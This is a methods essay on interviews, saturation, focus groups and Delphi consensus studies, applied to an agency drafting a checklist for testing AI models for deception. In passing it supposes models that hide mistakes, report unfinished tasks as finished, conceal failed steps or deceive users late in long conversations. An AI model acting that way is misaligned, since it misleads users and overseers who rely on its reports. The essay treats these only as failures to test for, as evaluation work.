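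The organisers' questions also shape the list. Of the 50 codes in the diabetes study, 21 came from the discussion guide and 29 from topics participants raised themselves. All 21 entered the codebook during the first two groups, making up half of its 42 codes at that point. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, call this circular, because if the questions become the themes, new themes will almost inevitably stop appearing early. An agency can help readers judge this influence by publishing its discussion guide and marking which items participants raised unprompted.

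### What a group adds and suppresses

People in a focus group respond to one another. One tester's story may remind another of a case she would never have thought of in an interview, which is the best reason to hold a group. But if a senior researcher starts by talking about invented citations, the group may spend the next half hour on them, and a junior tester with a different worry has to change the subject in front of people who might one day hire her.

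Guest and colleagues counted the people who raised each idea, because one talkative participant can inflate a count of mentions. This works well for private interviews, but in a group, five people who agree may have reached the same view separately, or four may have agreed with the first out of politeness. Counts can also understate concern, because someone who doesn't mention a problem may still think it is serious.

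Before anyone speaks, the moderator can ask everyone to write down the failures they have seen, then collect the notes. Company employees may need more privacy than that. The American medical library network NNLM (2016) notes that some questions call for group brainstorming and others for one-to-one discussion. It also summarises a comparison in which interviews were consistently better value for money than focus groups. For the deception checklist, it would make sense to interview the twelve separately about what they have seen, then bring them together to argue about definitions.

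### How soon the new ideas run out

Organisers usually defend the size of an interview study by saying they reached saturation. Until the 2000s, textbooks recommended saturation without indicating when to expect it. Guest, Bunce and Johnson tried to find out using 60 interviews, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, about how women discuss sex and how truthfully they answer researchers' questions. Almost all the women were sex workers. The researchers updated their codebook after every six transcripts.

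The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes. The analysts had found 80 of them after six interviews and 100 after twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five codes, four of which were variations on old ones. Twelve interviews had therefore produced 88% of the final 114 codes. (The 92% in FHI 360's *Riddle me this*, a summary from the researchers' own organisation, is the share of the Ghanaian codes.)

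For a safety checklist, the breakdown by frequency is more useful than the total:

| How many of the 60 women raised the idea | Codes | Found after 6 interviews | Found after 12 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 36 | 94% | 97% |
| A middling number | 39 | 56% | 83% |
| Few | 39 | 62% | 82% |

Twelve interviews turned up nearly everything that many women said but missed almost a fifth of what fewer women said. That is good enough for a researcher who wants to know what a community generally thinks. It is a bigger problem for the agency, which needs help finding the rare failures. Its experts could probably have listed the common ones without any interviews.

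Focus groups show a similar pattern. *How Many Focus Groups Are Enough?* (Guest, Namey and McKenna, 2017) analysed 40 groups in which African American men in Durham, North Carolina, discussed how they look after their health. The first group produced 64% of all themes, three groups produced 84% and six produced 90%. In the Atlanta diabetes study, one group produced 60% of the codes and four produced 94%. Of that study's codes, 21 came from the discussion guide and 29 from participants. The four groups produced 26 of the participants' 29 codes, or 90%, so the organisers' questions explain only a little of why most codes appeared so early.

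It takes fewer focus groups to hear about an issue than to understand it. Hennink, Kaiser and Weber therefore distinguish code saturation, when the issues have been heard, from meaning saturation, when further groups add no new side to an issue. They traced individual codes through all ten of their groups. "Food taste" reached meaning saturation after two, because everyone said that healthy food wasn't tasty. "Exercise barriers" came up in the first group, but young men talked about putting education first, older men about the weather, and young women about needing someone to go with them to classes. Most codes took five groups or more, and "cultural expectations" was still gaining new sides after all ten.

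An agency may need more interviews to understand a concern well enough to test for it than to identify it. It might hear in its first interview that models hide their mistakes, but need several more to learn that this happens mainly in long tasks, or only when the user has set a deadline. Without those details, nobody can write a good test for the problem.

Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on saturation, 17 of which used real data. Excluding a few outliers, researchers reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 focus groups. These ranges are narrow, but the studies were also similar. Fourteen of the 16 articles on interviews and focus groups dealt with health, and 18 of their 22 datasets came from similar participants, such as patients with the same disease. Hennink and Kaiser warn against applying the numbers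 to every study. A panel of machine learning researchers, lawyers and consumer advocates is much more varied than most of the groups in these studies.

### A stopping rule, step by step

Another weakness is that most of these percentages compare the codes found early with all the codes found by the end, so the last interview always brings the total to 100%, whatever the researchers missed. In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) make this objection to Guest's earlier work. Their alternative compares new themes with those from the first few interviews, so an organiser can use it while the study is running.

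The organiser first picks three numbers. The base size is the number of interviews that make up the starting list, the run length is the number of interviews to check at a time, and the new information threshold is the share of new themes low enough to justify stopping. In their worked example, these are four interviews, two interviews and 5%. The first four interviews produce 17, 8, 5 and 7 new themes, which makes a base of 37. The organiser then checks overlapping pairs:

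| Interviews checked | New themes | Share of the 37 base themes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 19% |
| 6 and 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% |
| 7 and 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3% |

The third pair falls below 5%, so the organiser stops after eight interviews and reports saturation at "6+2", meaning six interviews were enough and two more confirmed it. A stricter organiser could require a pair with no new themes, which in this example would mean continuing to 10+2. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou et al., 2018) describes a similar, older rule, in which researchers analyse ten interviews and then stop once three more in a row add no new themes.

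Guest, Namey and Chen tested their rule on three real sets of interviews, using a computer to redraw each set 10,000 times in random order. In two fairly uniform sets, the 5% rule typically stopped after six interviews, which had produced 78% or 79% of all the codes. In the third set, from women in Kenya and South Africa, it typically stopped after nine interviews with only 64% of the codes, and in an unlucky draw with 45% or less. Even the strictest version they tried, which stopped after three interviews in a row produced no new themes, captured only 76% of the codes in that set.

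An organiser can therefore follow the rule correctly and announce saturation with a third of the codes still missing. The rule is still a big improvement on the usual practice, because readers can see the three numbers and check the calculation. But it measures how fast new ideas are arriving, and in a varied group a temporary slowdown can be mistaken for saturation.

### The case against saturation

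Braun and Clarke have a deeper objection, at least for interpretive research. Researchers who claim saturation assume that themes already exist in the transcripts and that a careful analyst will eventually find them all. In the interpretive analysis they developed, the analyst builds the themes and may split, merge or drop codes until the end. Another reading is always possible, so "nothing new" has no clear meaning. Braun and Clarke suspect that other researchers reach saturation early partly because their codes are shallow. One of their examples is the code "denial" in the diabetes study, which largely summarises what participants openly said.

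The agency could do this kind of interpretive work. An analyst might notice that company employees say "errors" where the consumer representative says "lying", and ask what each side gains from its choice of word. A thirteenth interview or a second analyst might change the answer.

In *"Unsatisfactory Saturation"* (2013), O'Reilly and Parker criticize the use of saturation as a mark of quality for all qualitative research. Braun and Clarke cite them in support, and report that researchers claim saturation because reviewers and editors insist on it, often using a checklist. One widely used checklist for interview and focus group studies includes an item on whether the researchers discussed saturation. These claims are often unsupported. Hennink and her colleagues cite a review of 220 focus group studies in which 83% of those that explained their sample size appealed to saturation. Few of these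 researchers explained how they had assessed it, and many had run the number of groups they planned from the start.

Malterud and colleagues proposed information power in 2016 as a replacement: the more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists five considerations: how narrow the aim is, how closely participants fit it, whether the study builds on established theory, how good the conversations are, and whether the analysis compares cases or examines them singly. The agency has a narrow aim and well-chosen participants, which favour a small sample, but little established theory. Organisers using information power must explain their choice of sample, but the method doesn't produce a number, so a reader can't easily tell a good explanation from a convenient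 one.

Defenders of saturation accept part of this criticism. Guest, Bunce and Johnson agreed that anyone could find more themes in their transcripts. They asked how many interviews a given team, with a given method and purpose, needs to understand something well, and they thought the same team would be unlikely to find much more on a second pass. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, reply that the guidance on sample sizes is incomplete but not wrong in principle. Braun and Clarke concede that saturation may make sense when the questions are structured, the answers concrete and the participants similar.

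A safety checklist meets the first two conditions. Whether a model has ever reported an unfinished task as finished is a concrete question, and it's reasonable to ask whether more interviews would reveal more failures of that sort. Deciding what counts as deception is closer to the work Braun and Clarke have in mind, and no number of interviews will settle it. Most expert panels fail the third condition, or should be judged to fail it.

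### What twelve interviews are likely to miss

A little probability shows how much a small set of interviews can overlook. Suppose a share p of all experts hold a concern and would mention it if asked. A randomly chosen expert fails to raise it with probability 1 − p. If n experts answer independently, all of them fail to raise it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of hearing the concern at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

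If 10% of experts hold a concern, the chance that none of twelve experts holds it is 0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.28. This gives the 72% chance mentioned earlier that at least one of them does. If 5% hold the concern, that chance falls to 46%.

| Share who hold the concern | 6 interviews | 12 interviews | 29 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 93% | Over 99% | 14 |
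| 10% | 47% | 72% | 95% | 29 |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 25% | 299 |

A checklist is harder to complete because it has to capture many concerns. If there are ten concerns, each held by 10% of experts independently of the others, twelve interviews will reveal about seven on average, and all ten only about 4% of the time. An organiser may also want to hear a concern from two people, to rule out a misunderstanding. For a concern that 10% of experts hold, 29 interviews give an 80% chance of hearing it from at least two.

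Hennink and Kaiser object to formulas like this one because organisers rarely choose participants at random and don't know p in advance. They think the calculation makes a study look more scientific than it is. They're right that it can't predict when a study will saturate, but an agency can choose p instead of estimating it, by deciding how rare a concern it is prepared to miss. If it wants to catch what one expert in twenty has seen, it can tell before collecting any data that twelve interviews are too few.

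The formula also holds only if people mention the concerns they have. If half of those who hold a concern are company employees who don't feel free to mention it, the share who would raise it drops from 10% to 5%, and the chance of hearing it falls from 72% to 46%.

Members of a focus group don't count as independent participants either. They hear the same opening remarks and share one conversation and one hour, so if the group never reaches a topic, it misses every member's views on it. Braun and Clarke report that research in Durham needed eight interviews or three focus groups to find 80% of the codes, and 16 interviews or five groups to find 90%. A focus group was therefore worth about three interviews, though such groups often have six to ten members. If that held for the agency, two groups of six would be worth about six interviews, and the chance of hearing a concern that 10% of people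 hold would be 47%. This is a rough guess, since a good group may also help people remember concerns.

### Why similar people agree so soon

Interviews with similar people reach saturation quickly but can still miss important risks. Suppose a tenth of all experts are professional testers, and every tester, but nobody else, has seen models conceal failed steps. One interview with a tester would reveal the problem, and a random sample of twelve experts would include at least one tester 72% of the time. A panel of twelve university researchers would never reveal it. They would also start repeating one another sooner than a mixed group, so an agency using the 5% rule would stop interviewing earlier and be more confident in its list.

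Choosing people for their differences is therefore more efficient than simply adding more people. In the simulations in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017), researchers who picked each new source because it was likely to add something needed far fewer sources than those who picked at random. The diabetes study also suggests this. Many codes stopped gaining new aspects at the fifth group, when the organisers had heard from younger and older people of both sexes. A second group of the same kind often added something, but a third hardly ever did.

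FHI 360 suggests six to twelve interviews or three to six focus groups for each distinct kind of participant. The agency's panel has five kinds of people, so it would need 30 to 60 interviews, including at least six with lawyers, and the panel has only one lawyer. The agency could at least interview people outside the panel, starting with the kinds who have only one or two seats.

### Two AI documents that used interviews

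*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what a report on an AI evaluation should disclose. The checklist covers the justifications, assumptions and limitations of the work, as well as who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what conflicts of interest might affect them, and who reviewed the result. The researchers derived the items from 25 papers and refined the checklist in structured interviews with ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies.

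Ten independent interviews would have about a 65% chance of revealing a concern held by a tenth of experts. The risk of missing such a concern matters less here because the list depends more on the 25 papers than on the interviews. The papers aren't a fully independent check, since two of them had lead authors from the team. The 20 published evaluation reports that the team scored against the template are better support, because anyone can read them and verify the gaps the team found. Only three gave details of how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and none stated when its findings would go out of date.

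Staufer and colleagues also label the experts' statements P1 to P10, so readers can see how many people made each claim. Four of the ten said that auditors might welcome guidance on how long an audit should take. Two, a policy researcher and someone who supports evaluations and standards, said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level. Neither is described as a policymaker. The discussion of the findings never cites P2 or P10 and gives no stopping rule. The listed roles all involve making, writing up, studying or supporting evaluations. People who have to rely on the results, such as a hospital buying an AI system, might have asked for something else.

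The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is harder to assess. The Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models, drew its practices from interviews and workshops with safety experts at those companies. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, what the Forum asked them or how it turned their answers into a list. Its advice is sensible, though. It recommends that evaluators consult specialists in the risk at hand, test the whole product as well as the underlying model, and vary the wording of prompts, because small changes can produce very different scores. It also recommends testing both ordinary use and deliberate attacks, and considering how much risk a model adds to what a web search already makes possible.

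Company staff are probably the best source for practices like these, and the Forum calls its list preliminary and not exhaustive. But its experts all work for companies whose models are being tested, so they would agree early. The audit cards show what such a group might leave out. They record who paid the auditors, how they were selected and how much access they had to the model, none of which the Forum's practices cover. The Forum also recommends publishing some test questions and keeping others secret, so that developers can't train their models on the answers. That is a good reason for secrecy, though secrecy also suits the companies. Two or three interviews with outside auditors might fill these gaps, but another ten at the same firms probably wouldn't.

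## Running a Delphi study and reading its consensus

Once the agency has drawn up forty possible checklist items from interviews, it has to find out which ones its twelve experts support. A Delphi study measures their agreement in anonymous rounds, which keeps the most senior person from deciding the outcome. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much weight that agreement deserves.

### What RAND's seven experts agreed on

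In *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial of the method, which they had run at RAND about ten years earlier. The seven participants were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They had to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, without discussing the problem with one another. Between rounds, the organisers passed on facts and considerations that other members had found relevant.

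The first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. The highest estimate fell from 100 times the lowest to about twice.

Nobody could check whether the seven experts had moved closer to the true number. If it was 1,000, it fell within the range of their first estimates but outside the range of their last. They may have converged because they had all learned the same useful facts, or because the selection of facts they were all given had steered them, a risk Dalkey and Helmer acknowledged. Convergence shows that the procedure reduced disagreement, but researchers need questions with known answers to learn whether it also reduced error.

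### From draft items to a final vote

In a traditional Delphi study, panel members propose the items in an opening round. When organisers supply the list, usually from a literature review, the study is called a modified Delphi. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, ask researchers who modify the method to say exactly how.

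Drawing up a list from the literature can take a lot of work. To develop a standard format for reporting AI test results in *EVALUATION CARDS* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52, from which two reviewers independently extracted and coded 730 recommendations. No panel could rate 730 items carefully, so an organiser with a list that long has to merge and cut items, and those decisions shape the result before any expert votes.

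Each item should ask for one thing. A panel member who wants evaluators to test long conversations but not to publish every transcript can't honestly rate an item that combines both. A pilot catches some flawed items. In the MIT study discussed below, six experts completed a draft of the survey while thinking aloud. They pointed out that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a "catastrophic" loss, since some AI risks were already causing more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the category below ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither category. The team judged that an extra category would make the survey harder without adding much precision.

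Next, the agency should set and publish its consensus rule before anyone votes. Otherwise it could choose the rule after seeing which items would pass. For example, the rule might require at least 75% of members, or nine of the twelve, to rate an item 7 or above ("essential") on a scale from 1 to 9. The agency should also decide in advance how many rounds to hold and how to count members who leave.

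Members then rate the items alone, usually online. Their ratings are anonymous to one another, but the organisers can usually identify who gave each rating, because they have to send reminders and return each member's earlier answers. Anonymity is weak in a panel of twelve. If a comment cites case law, everyone will guess that the lawyer wrote it, so the organisers should remove such clues before passing comments on.

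After each round, members see how their rating compares with the group's and, in better studies, the reasons others gave. Some organisers use a real-time Delphi, in which members return whenever they like and software updates the group's answers continuously. This saves weeks, but the earliest votes determine the group result that later members first see.

Organisers can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when few ratings are still changing. Continuing until the panel agrees is a bad idea, because more rounds will probably produce agreement eventually, or at least lead some panellists to drop out.

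### Whether the extra rounds improve accuracy

Harold Sackman, who worked at RAND himself, was Delphi's harshest early critic. In *Delphi Critique* (1975) he argued that Delphi organisers ignored accepted standards for designing questionnaires and choosing samples, that anonymity let experts avoid answering for their judgements, and that much of the consensus came from pressure to conform. He wanted institutions to drop conventional Delphi until researchers had shown that it worked.

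Joseph Coates replied the same year that Delphi was a last resort for very complex problems that nobody could model adequately. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies had been done badly but thought it a mistake to blame the method. Both replies have some merit, but Goldschmidt's is less useful to a regulator, who has to rely on a particular study rather than on the method in general. Coates's reply justifies asking experts when there is no better option, but it doesn't justify the numbers they produce.

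Gene Rowe and George Wright collected the experimental evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In studies that compared Delphi groups with the simple average of estimates from people who never interacted, Delphi was more accurate in twelve, less accurate in two and about the same in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate five times, less accurate once and about the same twice. They found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured ways of running a group.

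That is a respectable record, and better than Sackman would have predicted, but it counts wins without measuring their size. Many of the experiments also used students and general knowledge questions, with feedback limited to a few statistics. Rowe and Wright thought that a proper Delphi, with real experts who exchange reasons, might do better. That's plausible, but experts on AI risk have less to draw on than a student who partly remembers a country's population. The comparison with a simple average matters most to the agency because the agency can calculate that average from the first round. If the second and third rounds change the result a lot, the agency should be able to explain why.

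### Whether a second panel would agree

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran the most informative test of repeatability, in *The reproducibility of a method to identify the overuse and underuse of medical procedures*. They set up three separate panels of nine doctors to judge when heart patients should have bypass surgery or have their arteries widened, and three more to judge when women should have a hysterectomy. The panels used the RAND-UCLA method, which is related to Delphi. Members first rate hypothetical cases alone, then meet to discuss the results and rate the cases again.

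Any two heart panels agreed on whether treatment was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of cases, and any two hysterectomy panels agreed in 70% to 88%. The heart figure overstates the panels' agreement, because two panels that each called a random 5% of cases inappropriate would still agree 90.5% of the time, mostly on cases neither called inappropriate. Researchers correct for this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for inappropriate treatment was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels, which is only moderate. The heart panels agreed more on when treatment was necessary, with a kappa of 0.83, which is very good.

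When Shekelle and colleagues applied the panels' criteria to the records of real heart patients, the share of treatments judged inappropriate varied by a factor of two depending on the panel. They concluded that such criteria could help compare groups of patients but shouldn't decide an individual's care. The agency's checklist may have the same limitation, since two panels could produce similar lists and still pass and fail different models.

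Other panels have agreed more closely. Christine Duffield (1993) gave two panels the same list of skills that a nursing manager might need, and they reached the same verdict on more than 90% of the skills. Most people in a profession probably know what its managers do, so this was an easier question than whether a treatment does more harm than good.

Resampling, the easier test that Akins and colleagues used on their panel of 23, has an extra weakness when the ratings come from the last Delphi round. It treats the ratings as independent, but by then every member has seen everyone else's answers. If a mistaken comment in round one swayed half the panel, every resample would be drawn from ratings it had already affected. A better test is to split the panel before the first round and keep the halves apart until the end, as SaferAI did. With only six people in each half, the agency's comparison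 would be rough, but it would still show which items depended on who happened to comment.

### Why members change their ratings

Suppose that eight of the twelve rate "test conversations of more than fifty turns" as essential in the first round. That is 67%, one vote short. The item could pass in the next round in several ways:

| What happens between rounds | Final vote | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
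| A tester shares logs in which a model deceives users only after turn fifty, and two members change their minds | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Two members see that they are in the minority and move towards the others | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| Two of the four opponents leave the panel | 8 of 10 | 80% |

All of these exceed 75%, and a report that gives only the final percentage would make them look nearly the same. Only the logs are a reason to trust the item more than after the first round.

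Panelists can feel pressure to conform even if they never meet. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant (1971) tested this in a Delphi study on the goals of a school of education. They told participants that the group had rated an item highly, when it had actually rated the item below average. In the next round, participants rated it well above average.

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some forecasters the reasons other people had given, showed others only statistics, and gave a third group no feedback. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least, but when they did change them, they tended to become more accurate. Sharing arguments therefore seems better for an organiser who wants accurate answers, though the panel will probably converge less than if it saw only averages.

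Departures are easier to detect. Michael Bardecki (1984) found that participants with more extreme views were more likely to drop out of a Delphi study. The agency can keep dropouts from distorting the result by counting their last recorded votes, which in the example would keep the item at 67%. It can also ask everyone who changes a rating by two points or more to explain why in a sentence. The explanations would help show whether people changed their ratings because of evidence, such as the logs, or to go along with the group.

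### How the consensus rule decides what passes

*Defining consensus* (2014), a review by Diamond, Grant and colleagues, shows how loosely researchers use the word. The review covers a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Ninety-eight set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of members in agreement, and the median threshold was 75%. Researchers concluded that they had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a numerical threshold beforehand in only 42 of those. Seventy of the 100 studies stopped after a planned number of rounds, while in 23 the decision to stop was related to reaching consensus.

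The choice of rule can matter more than another round of voting. Suppose the agency's twelve experts rate an item 1, 2, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. These are all rules that a reasonable organiser might adopt:

| Rule | These ratings | Does the item pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of at least 7 | 7 | Yes |
| At least 75% rate it 7 to 9 | 75% | Yes |
| At least 80% rate it 7 to 9 | 75% | No |
| At least 70% rate it 7 to 9, and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3 | 75% and 17% | No |
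| At least 90% are within one point of the median | 58% | No |

The two people who think the item is a mistake can block it under the fourth rule but not under the median rule. The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. An unnecessary test wastes some of the evaluators' time, whereas a missing one could let a deceptive model into government offices, so the agency has a good argument for a fairly low threshold. It should make that argument before the vote and publish all twelve ratings so that readers can apply another rule.

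Medical researchers have a standard for reporting consensus studies. In *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) list 35 items that a report should cover, including how the organisers recruited the panel, how they defined consensus, what feedback members received, how many people took part at each stage, which items the panel dropped or changed, and who paid. They developed the list using a modified Delphi. Logullo and colleagues stress that it doesn't tell researchers how to run a study. An organiser could follow it fully and still use a small panel of friends, although the report would make that easier to see.

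### How 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI

Saeri and colleagues, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, published their Delphi study in June 2026. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, on 24 risks from an existing classification. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. The team could track invitations through two of its four recruitment channels, where it invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered or came through professional networks.

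Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Losing 21% is normal for a study like this, though it would be worth comparing the first answers of the 58 who left with those of the people who stayed. The design reduced the sample more than dropout did, because experts rated only risks they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so no estimate rests on all 272 experts. This is a sensible way to avoid uninformed answers, but it also means that the people judging how bad a risk was had chosen to work on it.

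For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once for a world that carries on as now and once for a world in which companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic steps |
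|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means very little. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic steps, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 estimates into a chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably correlated. If the risks were independent, that chance would be 85% or more.

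These probabilities are averages, and the team applied no consensus rule to them. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel where everyone says about 20%, or one where half say 3% and half say 40%. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. It would therefore be wrong to cite the study as evidence of a consensus that AI has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe through dangerous capabilities.

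The form of the question may have raised the estimates too. Someone unsure how to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, and people asked to fill in boxes tend to drift toward an even split. The highest estimates in the study are close to 20%. The experts' average severity was above the 3.0 that an even split would give, so they weren't simply dividing the points equally. But if they put a few points in the last box out of caution, that would help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, even with pragmatic steps. Asking some of the panel directly for the chance of a catastrophe would have tested this.

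The panel also rated seven kinds of actor on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. It judged users and the affected public most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of the 227 people whose type of employer the study reports, nine worked for a frontier AI company and twelve for a government, so the groups given most of the responsibility made up only 9%. That doesn't make the judgement wrong, and one expert compared AI companies with social media platforms, which are in the best position to intervene. But the judgement is partly about who ought to act, and Saeri and colleagues point out that more data wouldn't settle that.

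The team acknowledges other limits. Domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and worried people may be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk. Of the participants who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe. Experts may have imagined quite different policies when they read "pragmatic", and the team didn't ask which measures would work. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank had no influence on the data or analysis.

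The feedback was better than in many Delphi studies. Members saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments, some written by AI. To save time, the survey also filled in each person's earlier answers. This probably reduced dropout, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that someone reconsidered it.

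### Agreement at the ends of the scale

For vulnerability and responsibility, which experts rated from 1 to 5, the team did set a consensus rule, but it appears in three versions. The methods section requires at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. A supplementary file gives the second threshold as more than 50%, and the chart captions include only the 90% requirement. If 34 experts rated a risk and 31 were within one point of the median, including 19 exactly on it, the result would count as consensus under the last two versions but not the first.

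Agreement in the study was strongest at the extremes. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", and on 14% of those rated moderately vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable and disagree about the middle of the scale.

Part of the difference may come from the scale. If the median is 5, more than half of the ratings must be 5, because there are no higher ratings to balance the lower ones. The 50% condition is then met automatically and the 60% condition nearly so. A median of 3 does not guarantee this, since 45% of experts could be above it and 45% below. By contrast, the 90% condition is stricter at a median of 5, where it accepts only ratings of 4 and 5, than at a median of 3, where it accepts 2, 3 and 4.

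To see how these effects combine, suppose experts' real opinions about two actors follow bell curves centred on 3 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Everyone rounds to the nearest number on the scale, which stops at 5, so anyone whose opinion is higher has to choose 5.

| | Opinions centred on 3 | Opinions centred on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the median | 42% | 71% |
| Within one point of it | 90.4% | 95.2% |
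| Consensus with the 60% condition? | No | Yes |
| Consensus with the 50% condition? | No | Yes |
| Consensus with neither condition? | Yes, just | Yes |

The experts disagree equally about both actors, but under the two stricter versions they reach consensus only on the second. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.9, they would still reach consensus on the second actor under all three versions, but on the first under none. Because the scale stops at "extremely vulnerable", an expert who thinks users are far worse off than that gives the same rating as one who thinks the label is accurate.

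This shows only that a gap like 81% against 14% could arise without any difference in real disagreement. Experts may well find it easier to agree that the public is exposed to fraud than to say how exposed a specialised developer is, and they gave reasons for some of these judgements in their written comments. The data are public, so a statistician could fit a model that allows for the ends of the scale and estimate how much of the gap remains. Until somebody does, I'd treat the high agreement on extreme vulnerability as real but overstated.

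### What 121 participants agreed about testing AI

Evals Consensus ran its Delphi on what evaluators should do when they test AI models. It planned to register its protocol in advance, with input from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The study had 121 participants in four stakeholder groups, and 27 of the 32 proposed practices passed. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported the launch of the resulting guidance, which followed both the Delphi and a public consultation. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations.

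A pass rate of 84% is encouraging, but it depends heavily on how the organisers word the items. Almost everyone can support an item such as "evaluators should document their methods", but far fewer will support one that specifies which logs a company must hand over and by when. A regulator may therefore learn more from the five practices that failed than from several of the 27 that passed, because the failures show where the panel's agreement ends.

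The split into groups matters even more, because a single percentage for all 121 panelists can hide a conflict between groups. AI labs hold the models and would bear much of the burden of disclosure. Auditors would gain work from any practice that calls for outside testing, and regulators need results they can compare between companies. If the four groups were about equal in size and the threshold were 75%, a practice could pass with all 30 members of one group against it, because the other 91 panelists make up 75.2% of the panel. If labs had only 15 seats, all 15 could object and the practice could still get 88% support.

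Some clinical researchers try to prevent this by requiring at least one high rating from every stakeholder group. That's a very weak safeguard when a group has thirty members. Requiring a majority within each group would be better. For practices that only labs can carry out, such as giving outsiders access to a model's logs, the results should also show the labs' vote separately. Labs might object out of self-interest or because of a real technical obstacle, so readers need their reasons as well as the count.

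People and organisations around the world signed a public statement that accompanied the guidance. Their signatures show a willingness to support it publicly, which helps get it adopted. But the signatures add little evidence to the Delphi result, because signatories respond to a finished text and can see who else has signed.

The two June studies aren't fully independent of each other either, which is hard to avoid in a small field. David Manheim is head of methodology at Evals Consensus, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. He is also a contributing author of the MIT study, and many of that study's contributing authors served on its panel.

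Agreement on good practice is also weak evidence of what people do. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results, the evaluator gave 16.6% of those settings and the developer 0.0%. Repeating that count a year after the guidance came out would show whether labs have changed what they publish.

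## Eliciting and combining expert probabilities

After the Delphi study, the agency knows which tests its twelve experts want. To set a pass mark, it also needs to know how often a model that just reaches the mark would deceive people in ordinary use. Nobody can look up that rate in advance, so the agency has to ask each expert for an estimate and how uncertain they are about it, and keep that uncertainty when combining the answers. A single figure from each expert isn't enough, because 5 in 10,000 could be a well-founded estimate or a wild guess.

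### Defining the quantity and splitting it up

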